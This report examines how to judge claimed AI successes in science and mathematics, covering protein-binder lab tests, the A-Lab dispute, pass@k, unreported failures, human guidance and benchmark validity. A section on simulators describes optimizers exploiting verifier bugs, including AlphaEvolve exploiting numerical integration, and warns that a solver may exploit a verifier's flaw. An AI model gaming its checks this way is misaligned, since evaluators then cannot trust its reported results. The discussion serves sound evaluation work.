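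In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to everyday decisions. He thinks Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considers checking generally easy, and he disagrees. Wentworth says most of the goods in his house probably have flaws that he has never noticed but would pay to remove. In the discussion, he gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He says that even if he had a proof that one refrigerator was the best choice, he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

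One reply is that this is not a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory, because nobody has stated it precisely enough for a computer to solve at all. Another is that people gain a great deal by relying on others' work, even when they can't check it perfectly. That is a good reason to delegate, but it doesn't give an evaluator a sound verifier. A proof could settle the (7,5) problem because "best" has an exact definition there, but for the refrigerator someone would first have to decide what to measure.

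## Simulations and laboratory experiments as costly verifiers

A proposed drug or material can pass every check in a computer program and still fail in the laboratory. Only a physical experiment can show whether it works, and experiments are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. Researchers therefore run cheaper checks first and test only the most promising candidates in a laboratory.

### From a computer score to a second laboratory

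In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, for five scorpion toxins. Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó* (2026) reports that Claude generated 318,484 designs and scored 553,052 design-toxin pairings. The work took about 10,000 hours of GPU time, according to TGRT Haber's *Akrep zehrine karşı yapay zeka protein yaptı! Panzehir için umut veren çalışma*. That is about a minute of GPU time per pairing, including design generation.

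Claude chose 180 designs for testing, and the researchers added 31 more with its help. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the 211 proteins and measured how strongly they bound to the toxins. A design passed if it bound consistently in both laboratories, met a threshold for binding strength and did not detectably bind to an unrelated human protein. Seventeen designs (8%) passed.

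Both laboratories were needed because an assay (a laboratory measurement) can have false passes too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs bind, and an assay wrongly passes 1% of the rest. It will produce about ten false passes, as many as the real binders. If a second laboratory makes errors independently at the same rate, only about 0.1 false passes will survive both tests. But Adaptyv and Twist used the same measurement technique, so a flaw in it could have caused the same false passes in both laboratories.

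Some teams add a physics simulation between the score and the laboratory. Simulations of moving atoms typically advance about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so simulating one microsecond takes 500 million steps, or nearly six days at 1,000 steps per second. Strong binders can stay attached to their targets for minutes. Designers often calculate the energy of a fixed arrangement of atoms instead. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that earlier methods that used these calculations generally had success rates below 1%, partly because the energy formulas were inaccurate.

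The costs in the table are rough orders of magnitude for one candidate protein.

| Check | Cost | Time | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | Cents | Seconds to minutes | High confidence in a protein that doesn't fold or bind |
| Physics simulation | Cents to hundreds of dollars | Minutes to weeks | Inaccurate forces; too little simulated time |
| First assay | Hundreds of dollars | Weeks for a whole batch | Proteins that clump together or stick to everything |
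| Controlled experiment in cells or animals | Thousands of dollars or more | Weeks to years | Too few samples; effects that differ in people |
| Independent replication | About as much as the original experiment | About as long as the original | Flaws in a method or material that both laboratories use |

Laboratories can test many proteins at once, so a batch takes little longer than a single protein. In an earlier project with Anthropic, Twist tested 1,260 binders against 15 targets in less than three weeks, according to Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*.

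### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a system generates 10,000 designs, of which 1% work. A filter based on a computed score passes 80% of the working designs and 5% of the others.

| | Working designs | Other designs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Passed by the filter | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Rejected by the filter | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Of the 575 designs that pass the filter, 80 work, or about 14%. With the filter, the laboratory finds about 14 times as many working designs per test, but about six in seven tests will still fail.

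The hit rate also depends on the quality of the designs. The same filter would give a hit rate of 64% if 10% of the unfiltered designs worked, but only 1.6% if 0.1% of them did. A laboratory hit rate therefore measures the generator and the filter together.

If a second filter had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first filter's, it would pass 64 of the 80 working designs and about 25 of the 495 others, raising the hit rate to 72%. But two structure predictors trained on the same database of known proteins may well be wrong about the same designs, in which case the second filter would help less.

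### What a laboratory budget can measure

If each test costs $200, a budget of $20,000 pays for 100 tests. Testing 100 of the 575 designs would yield about 14 hits, but the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 9% to 22%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a system with a 14% hit rate and one with a 20% hit rate, an evaluator would need to test about 600 designs from each.

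The scorpion project shows the same limits. The laboratories tested about one in every 1,500 of the designs Claude generated. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, akrep zehrine karşı 318 bin protein tasarladı* reports that 11 of the 60 designs intended for a single toxin passed, a hit rate of 18% (confidence interval about 11% to 30%). Of the other 151 tested designs, only six passed, and no design passed against more than one toxin.

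Tests of the selected designs also can't show how many good ones the filter rejected. In the example above, only 20 of the 9,425 rejected designs work, so a laboratory testing them at random would need about 470 tests to find each working design. Few evaluators would spend their budget that way, so they usually know much more about a filter's false passes than about the good designs it rejects.

### Hit rates for protein binders

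The *dissociation constant*, or Kd, measures how strongly a binder attaches to its target. It is the concentration of free binder at which half the target molecules are bound. At a free binder concentration C, the share of targets bound is C / (C + Kd). At 10 nanomolar (10 nanomoles per litre), a binder with a Kd of 4 nanomolar occupies about 71% of its targets, while one with a Kd of 1 micromolar (1,000 nanomolar) occupies about 1%.

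Published hit rates depend on how tightly a design must bind to count as a success. Naughton's *How to Design Antibodies* explains that researchers often count any design with a Kd below 1 micromolar, although a binder near that cutoff would probably be too weak to use as a treatment.

Success rates also depend heavily on the target. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates from 10% to 100% for an automated design program. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes tests of more than a million candidates for 133 targets, with hit rates of up to 63.5%. The highest rate across many targets is a poor guide to the rate on a new one.

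In August 2026, Anthropic published a more complete account of an earlier binder campaign. Adaptyv Bio tested 1,320 designs by Claude models against 15 targets and found that 354 (26.8%) bound. It measured each design in duplicate at five concentrations. Claude produced binders for every target except MBP. The results exclude another target whose measurements were unreliable.

Designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so the campaign is closer to 15 observations than to 1,320. The hit rate on 15 different targets could easily be much higher or lower than 26.8%. If the designs were independent, the margin of error would be only about 2.4 percentage points.

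### Comparison with human designers

Adaptyv had already run open competitions on some of these targets and tested entrants' designs in its own laboratory. Testing designs in the same laboratory removes one large source of disagreement between studies. The Nipah virus competition alone drew a few hundred entrants, and Adaptyv screened more than 10,000 designs, according to Asimov Press' *How to Design Antibodies*.

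The table compares the campaign with earlier competitions. The RBX1 hit rates come from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*, and the other figures come from IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions*. A lower Kd means stronger binding.

| Target and measure | Competition | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| RBX1, hit rate | 3.7% | 40% |
| TREM2, hit rate | 38.3% | 80% |
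| RBX1, best Kd | 25.7 nanomolar | 3.9 nanomolar |
| 15-PGDH, best Kd | 1,700 nanomolar | 33.4 nanomolar |

Claude's best designs would have won five of the six competitions. This is good evidence that it can use existing design tools well, but it does not show that experts with the same resources would have done worse. Competition hit rates average over everyone who entered, and later contestants can use better tools. Claude also started with a protocol written by an expert.

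Claude also had a large computing budget. The Next Web reports that Anthropic allowed it up to 12,500 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s in a 48-hour session covering all the targets, equivalent to about 260 processors running continuously. When Claude worked on one target at a time, the limit was 2,500 processor-hours per target. A fairer comparison would give human experts the same tools, computing time and number of laboratory tests.

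Under the same conditions, in the session covering all targets, 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs bound their targets, compared with 22.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, so the way Anthropic organized the work made a bigger difference than the choice of model.

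### How well computed scores predict binding

A typical filter predicts the structure of a designed protein attached to its target, then checks the prediction's confidence score and how closely it matches the intended structure. Small changes to the cut-offs can greatly change the apparent success rate. In *AlphaDesign*, 39.1% of one group of designs passed a standard test, which required the predicted and intended structures to differ by less than 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Only 6% of the same designs passed a stricter test with a limit of 1 ångström and a different confidence measure. Both tests were computational, so neither figure is a laboratory hit rate.

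*ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard evaluation rules because studies that use different predictors and cut-offs can't be compared fairly.

The best test of a score is to compare it with laboratory results. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* did this for 3,766 designed binders that laboratories had tested on 15 targets. It calculated more than 200 features for each design and found that a score called ipSAE, which focuses on the surface where the binder meets its target, worked best. Its average precision, a measure of how well a score ranks real binders above failures, was 1.4 times that of a commonly used alternative. Performance varied by target, so a score that works well on one protein may work much worse on another.

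Structural scores can also miss problems unrelated to the binding surface. In *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, most designs failed because the proteins did not remain as single molecules. Bozkurt, in *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, re-analysed two open competitions with 11,984 and 603 designs and found that features learned from natural proteins carried information about success that structural scores missed.

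### Designs that exploit the simulator

A filter's error rates can get worse when a solver searches for designs that pass it. For example, Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate a weight bouncing on a spring, adds energy at every step. With about 63 steps per bounce, each step adds 1%, so after 100 steps the weight has 2.7 times its original energy. A solver asked to design a fast machine could score well by filling it with springs, even though no real machine could get energy that way.

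The computer artist Karl Sims described this risk in 1994, after evolving simulated creatures that could swim and walk. He warned that such creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that let them gain energy from nothing. AlphaEvolve used irregular functions to exploit numerical integration in much the same way.

A similar problem can arise with proteins. BindCraft runs the structure predictor AlphaFold2 in reverse, searching for a protein that is predicted to fit the target. If AlphaFold2 gives certain shapes undeservedly high confidence scores, the search may lead towards them. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, researchers evolved proteins on a computer. The first designs of two types had high AlphaFold2 confidence scores, but most did poorly in the laboratory. The researchers dropped one type from the next round and looked for better filters for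 the other. The search may have exploited AlphaFold2's errors, but the proteins could also have failed for reasons that AlphaFold2 does not predict.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by checking designs with a predictor that the solver did not use. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes an antibody fragment, designed to bind the virus that causes COVID-19, that bound to the intended site but in the wrong orientation. When the researchers later ran the newer AlphaFold3 on the design, it predicted the actual orientation, so running it before testing would have led them to reject the design.

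The antibody fragment also shows why a positive binding test does not confirm the mechanism. A laboratory that measured only binding strength would have counted the fragment as a success. The researchers discovered the error only because they also determined the fragment's structure.

### Binding a toxin is not an antidote

The tests in the scorpion project measured only whether the proteins attached to lab-made toxins. A protein can attach to a toxin without covering the part that does the damage. But Citrini Research, an investment research firm that worked with Anthropic on the project, presented the result as an antidote to scorpion venom.

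One design, Cn2-B1, competed for its target with an antibody that neutralizes the toxin in mice. This makes it more likely that Cn2-B1 would block the toxin too, but nobody had tested it in cells or animals. According to Infobae, Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel of the Technical University of Denmark said that finding a good binder for snake and scorpion toxins is relatively easy, but turning one into a medicine is hard. A useful treatment would also have to be safe, remain stable in the body and work against whole venom, which contains many substances.

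### The A-Lab's new materials

Misreading an assay can produce false passes even when the experiment went well. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their collaborators reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They had chosen targets that computer calculations predicted would be stable. The A-Lab chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and used X-rays to identify what it had made.

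X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared each measured pattern with the one expected for the target compound. But two materials can have very similar patterns, especially when they contain the same elements in slightly different arrangements.

In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. The calculations had also assumed that each element occupied its own positions in the crystal, although in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. The critics thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

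The Berkeley team defended the project as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do, and the robots had planned and carried out many experiments without human help. But the reported success rate depended on the analysis of the X-ray patterns, and making more samples would not have corrected an error in that analysis that affected most of them.

### An enzyme system that another group was studying

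In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents identified about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote detailed reports on 20.

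One agent noticed a long series of DNA repeats beside an enzyme's gene. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, named the system ART and reported that the repeats produce distinct pieces of RNA when a virus infects bacteria. This suggests that the repeats do something, but the system's function is still unknown. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that the experiments had not shown whether the enzyme is active or uses these RNAs.

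An evaluator also can't calculate a hit rate from one promising lead. That would require laboratory results for all 20 systems the agents reported on, and preferably for some they passed over.

The system's novelty was also disputed. Diario TI notes that a 2021 paper had already described such an enzyme in one virus, along with the non-coding DNA next to it. Claude's contribution was to recognize the repeats, connect them with a neighbouring gene and propose that the three parts form a family of systems.

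Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he said he discovered the enzymes in 2022 and that his group discovered the RNAs more than a year before the announcement. The group had used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models.

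Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Both accounts could be true, since Mestre's group may have found the system first and Claude may have found it independently. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check, and the laboratory results would be the same whether or not Claude found the system independently.

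Mestre's account suggests that human experts could have made the discovery. But comparing his four years with Claude's 21 hours would be misleading, because his group was not trying to complete the same search as quickly as possible, and the 21 hours exclude Anthropic's laboratory work.

Evaluators can check an AI system's hypotheses against unpublished findings. In February 2025, Google reported such a test of its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and ranks research ideas. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the result. The system's top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA pick up tails from different viruses, which matched the group's findings. This check needed no new experiments. However, an earlier paper by the group had contained part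 of the idea, so the system did not have to find the whole answer itself.

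## What a verified success says about the solver

A sound verifier settles whether a solution is right, but not whether the solver has superhuman ability. The same solution could come from a system that solves such problems routinely, from one lucky run in ten thousand, or from a forgotten paper. An evaluator also has to find out:

- how many times the solver attempted the problem;
- which other problems it attempted and failed to solve;
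- what people contributed;
- how much of the solution was already known;
- which people the result beats, and under what conditions.

### Repeated attempts

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes the verifier. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of about 40% and a pass@100 of more than 99%. Evaluators can estimate pass@k from recorded runs by calculating the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one pass. For example, if a model passes two of four runs, only one of the six possible pairs contains two failures, so its estimated pass@2 is 5/6.

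With a sound verifier that is easy to run, a user can try the model 100 times and keep an attempt that passes. If nobody can check the work, the user can't pick out the good attempt, and only pass@1 matters. A high pass@100 on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about work that nobody can check.

Repeated attempts also give an unsound verifier more chances to accept a wrong solution. Suppose it accepts 0.5% of wrong solutions, and a solver submits 200 wrong ones. The chance that it rejects them all is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is about 63%. A system with no ability to solve the problem would appear to solve it more often than not. To keep that chance below 1%, the verifier would have to accept fewer than one wrong solution in 20,000.

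This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a solver that finds a flaw in the verifier may need only one attempt to exploit it. An evaluator should therefore confirm an important success with a different kind of check.

Once a solution is confirmed, further runs can show whether the success was a fluke. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI found that three models could solve it at least some of the time in its standard setup. OpenAI likewise measured its models' success rate at different levels of computing power after one of them disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

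### The missing denominator

AI companies often announce the problems their models solved without listing the ones they failed. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from Astra. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called them "a selection". OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The cost per result could have been as high as $4,000 if there were ten such failures, or $200,000 if there were 990.

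*FrontierMath Erdős* was a response to this problem. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

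Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and Astra resolved the same two conjectures every time and three others at least once. These repeated successes are stronger evidence than the initial result of two against zero, which alone could easily be luck.

| Conjecture | Official run | Successes across all attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolved, but over budget | 2 of 4 | $405 |
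| 74 | Resolved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Resolved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Not resolved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Not resolved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The five cheapest successes cost $1,586 in total, but Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 per conjecture resolved. Much of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. An announcement that gave only the cost of those five successes would make the work look very cheap.

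The score also depends on the budget. Astra's prices were not public during the official run, so Epoch tracked Astra's spending with a cheaper model's prices, which let Astra spend nearly twice as much as intended. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in that run, but Epoch left the disproof out of the score because it had cost $405.

The choice of problems matters even more. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none of Bloom's conjectures, although it had resolved 43% of a sample of OEIS conjectures on a smaller budget. Some of its failures may have come from having to formalize its arguments in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

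### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, it did report that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. But dividing the 372 published families of results by 4,000 does not give a success rate. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved other problems too. A family can also contain several results, some of them partial solutions.

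It is also unclear who chose the 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had thought of some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model could have favoured questions it was likely to answer, which Bloom's fixed list prevents.

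The number of correct results is uncertain too. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts affected by a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Those 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but mathematicians have had little time to read the rest. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland expected most manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

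Outsiders can partly check the release against Bloom's list. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that people and AI systems had resolved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts. Even if OpenAI's model had resolved all 17, three-quarters of the list would have remained open. Outsiders don't know how many of the 68 it attempted.

### What people contributed

People can help an AI system by choosing a promising problem, guiding its work or recognizing which of its many outputs is worth pursuing. This help can affect the result without appearing in the solution.

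OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem involved people at several stages. According to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026), the company tried its new model on the open Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Their result looked promising, so OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. It also used its coding tool Codex to collect useful findings from separate groups of agents and add them to later prompts. Eventually, about 10,000 agents were running at once.

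The success belongs to a system that included OpenAI's staff, who decided where to concentrate the computing power, although the agents may well have written every line of the proof. By contrast, The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt. This leaves much less room for human guidance, but a single prompt can still contain a decisive hint, and OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

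In Levent Alpöge's account of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, his collaboration with Claude became less equal as it went on. In a note quoted by Mint (2026), he wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He said his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. If his account is accurate, Claude did far more than carry out his instructions. But these remarks do not show who proposed the main approach, how often Alpöge rejected a bad direction, or whether someone with less mathematical training could have obtained the same proof. The Lean checks do not answer those questions either, because they only confirm the theorem.

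An evaluator can test how much human guidance mattered by removing it. People had guided the original solution to the hypergraph problem, and Epoch reran the problem in its standard setup, which had no human guide. Someone still had to pick the problem, though, and a problem that one model has just solved is a much more promising choice than a random one.

### What was already known

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. A perfect verifier would have accepted the solutions if they were correct. Finding them was useful, but it showed skill at searching the literature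 rather than at solving open problems.

Many cases are harder to classify because the solver combines known ideas in a new way. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, so this doesn't disqualify the result, but it means the step was smaller than it would seem to a reader who didn't know those papers.

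A solver's prior knowledge can also include unpublished work. Before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had obtained a closely related result on the Euler equations, and Buckmaster said they had put drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them. OpenAI later said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Outsiders can't confirm this without access to the company's records.

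The models in *FrontierMath Erdős* could not have copied a known solution, because nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026 and the models' training data ended in June or earlier. They also had no internet access. By Epoch's preliminary count, Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments, which would be surprising if Astra were reciting one obscure paper.

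### Superhuman compared with whom?

People use "superhuman" for at least three different achievements, which require different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Faster or cheaper than an expert | Experts' time and cost on the same tasks, to the same standard and with the same tools; the system's total includes failed attempts, setup and checking |
| Better than the best individual | Top people working on the same new tasks with equal time, tools and number of attempts; enough tasks to rule out luck |
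| Beyond what the field had achieved | A result that nobody had published, a careful search for earlier work, and signs that capable people had seriously tried |

Open problems are a poor test of whether an AI is faster than experts, because no expert has solved them. *FrontierMath Erdős* estimates that resolving one of Bloom's conjectures costs roughly $10,000 at the official success rate. This may be cheap for an important result, but nobody knows what it would cost to have mathematicians resolve the same conjectures. A fair comparison needs new tasks that people can complete.

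Equal time is also hard to define for a system that can run many copies of itself. OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. If all 10,000 worked throughout, that was 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. A mathematician given 88 hours would have had the same time by the clock but far less total working time. An evaluator who wants to compare reasoning ability should therefore limit total computing power as well as time. A customer who wants the answer quickly may not care how many agents produced it.

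If the system can run code and search the literature, the human experts should be able to do so too. If they can also use other AI models, the evaluation compares a system working alone with a person who has AI help. Either comparison can be useful, as long as the evaluator states which one it is. Programming contests and olympiads make some of these conditions equal, but they set problems that people can finish in hours.

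Astra's disproof of conjecture 1 is strong evidence of an achievement beyond the field. The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The problem dates from 1931, and mathematicians had since proved partial results from both directions. Their best construction brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest number can be less than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small.

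This does not mean Astra is better than the best mathematicians in general. It failed to resolve 63 of the 68 conjectures, and a famous problem can sometimes be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Bloom's list also tests only the ability to answer questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites Daniel Litt's observation that he often finds it much harder to come up with the statement of a crucial lemma, or intermediate theorem, than to prove it.

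Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He was judging the importance of the result, which doesn't depend on how much computing power OpenAI used, whereas a claim about the solver's ability has to take that into account.

### What to disclose

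In September 2026, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel, urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their mathematical results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes what the company released the next month: estimates of computing power, statistics on the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But it gave neither the prompts nor the model's name. To let readers judge the solver as well as the solution, a report should disclose:

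1. the full solution and the verifier, with any known errors or exploits;
2. every problem attempted, who chose the list and when;
3. the number of attempts at each problem, and the total time and cost, including failures;
4. the model, prompts, tools and internet access;
5. what people did to guide the work or select the result;
6. the end date of the training data, the search for earlier solutions and any access to unpublished work;
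7. the people used for comparison, with their time, tools and number of attempts.

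## Choosing tasks that stand in for a wider ability

If a company discloses everything on that list and its system has solved most of the problems, readers know how good the system is at problems like those. Whether it is also good at mathematical research depends on how well the problems represent research.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they test traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that its score is good evidence about the trait or ability it is supposed to measure. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide it into narrower questions, including these:

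- **Content validity:** do the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability?
- **Predictive validity:** does the score forecast later performance?
- **Convergent and discriminant validity:** does the score agree with other tests of the same ability, and not with tests of different ones?

The AIME, an American math competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems therefore doesn't predict how well the model would do with larger numbers.

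Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. In 81% of the benchmarks, at least some answers were scored by exact matching, while only 13% used human ratings. Combining many such benchmarks doesn't fix a weakness they all share. For example, using ten sets of final-answer problems instead of one measures more precisely how well a model finds final answers, but still provides little evidence about its proofs.

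### From an ability to a set of tasks

An evaluator can choose tasks in four steps:

1. **Name the ability and the decision that depends on it.** A mathematician who wants to hand over a lemma needs to know how often a system proves short statements correctly. In early 2026, a high-school student asked the Fields medallist Martin Hairer whether AI would soon make mathematicians useless, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Answering the student requires evidence about the whole job.
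2. **List the component skills.** *First Proof* (2026), from a project that tests AI on mathematicians' unpublished research, names three: choosing questions, developing theories for approaching them, and finding and proving answers.
3. **Find checkable tasks that need each skill.** First Proof's own problems need only the third.
4. **Record what is missing.** Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, say they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

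Evaluators can limit the claim to what the tasks cover. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls frontier AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". Evaluators can test that claim with open problems, but the results would not show that AI is superhuman at mathematics as a whole.

Scoring each skill separately also helps. First Proof graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately in its third batch. GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly, but First Proof (2026) reports that only four of its solutions had adequate citations.

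### Criteria that conflict

Careful grading takes a lot of expert time. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that First Proof's organizers found some of the AI proofs from their informal first round nearly impossible to vet. For the third batch, 30 experts met for two days to grade at most 50 solutions, or more than a day of expert time per solution. Those problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, while OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof runs to 1,147. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI initially withheld the proof while five physicists decided what to do with it.

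A language model can grade proofs much more cheaply but less reliably. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland et al., 2026) contains 300 theorem-proving tasks from computer science papers. A cheap model compares each submission with the published proof four times, and the submission passes if at least three of the four verdicts are favourable. This judge agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, though the researchers appear to have tuned its instructions on the same proofs.

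As with any unsound verifier, such errors matter most on hard tasks. If the judge misjudged 10% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones, a system that could prove only 3% of the theorems would score about 12%.

Judges of solutions to unsolved problems have no published proof to compare them with. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models attempt 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and four models judge the results. The judges accepted 15, 13, 9 and 9 of Astra's solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous judge of OpenAI's two models and the strictest judge of the other five. It may be the best of the four at finding errors, or it may favour arguments like its own, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

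Problems that people have already solved allow AI systems to be compared with humans, but AI systems may soon solve them all. First Proof's contributors report that their solutions took from several days for one problem to four or five months of serious effort by two mathematicians for another. In June 2026, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. In October, each problem in a new set was solved correctly by at least one system. Open problems leave more room for improvement but have no human solution for comparison.

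Secrecy prevents leaks but makes results harder to reproduce. The March version of the HorizonMath paper, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), objects to Epoch AI's private, paid verifiers, though Epoch offers to run a verifier for anyone who emails a solution. *TCS-Bench* is public, but its theorems come from papers published since 2020, so models may have seen the proofs in training. First Proof keeps its problems secret until the test is over and then publishes everything, so it needs new problems for every batch.

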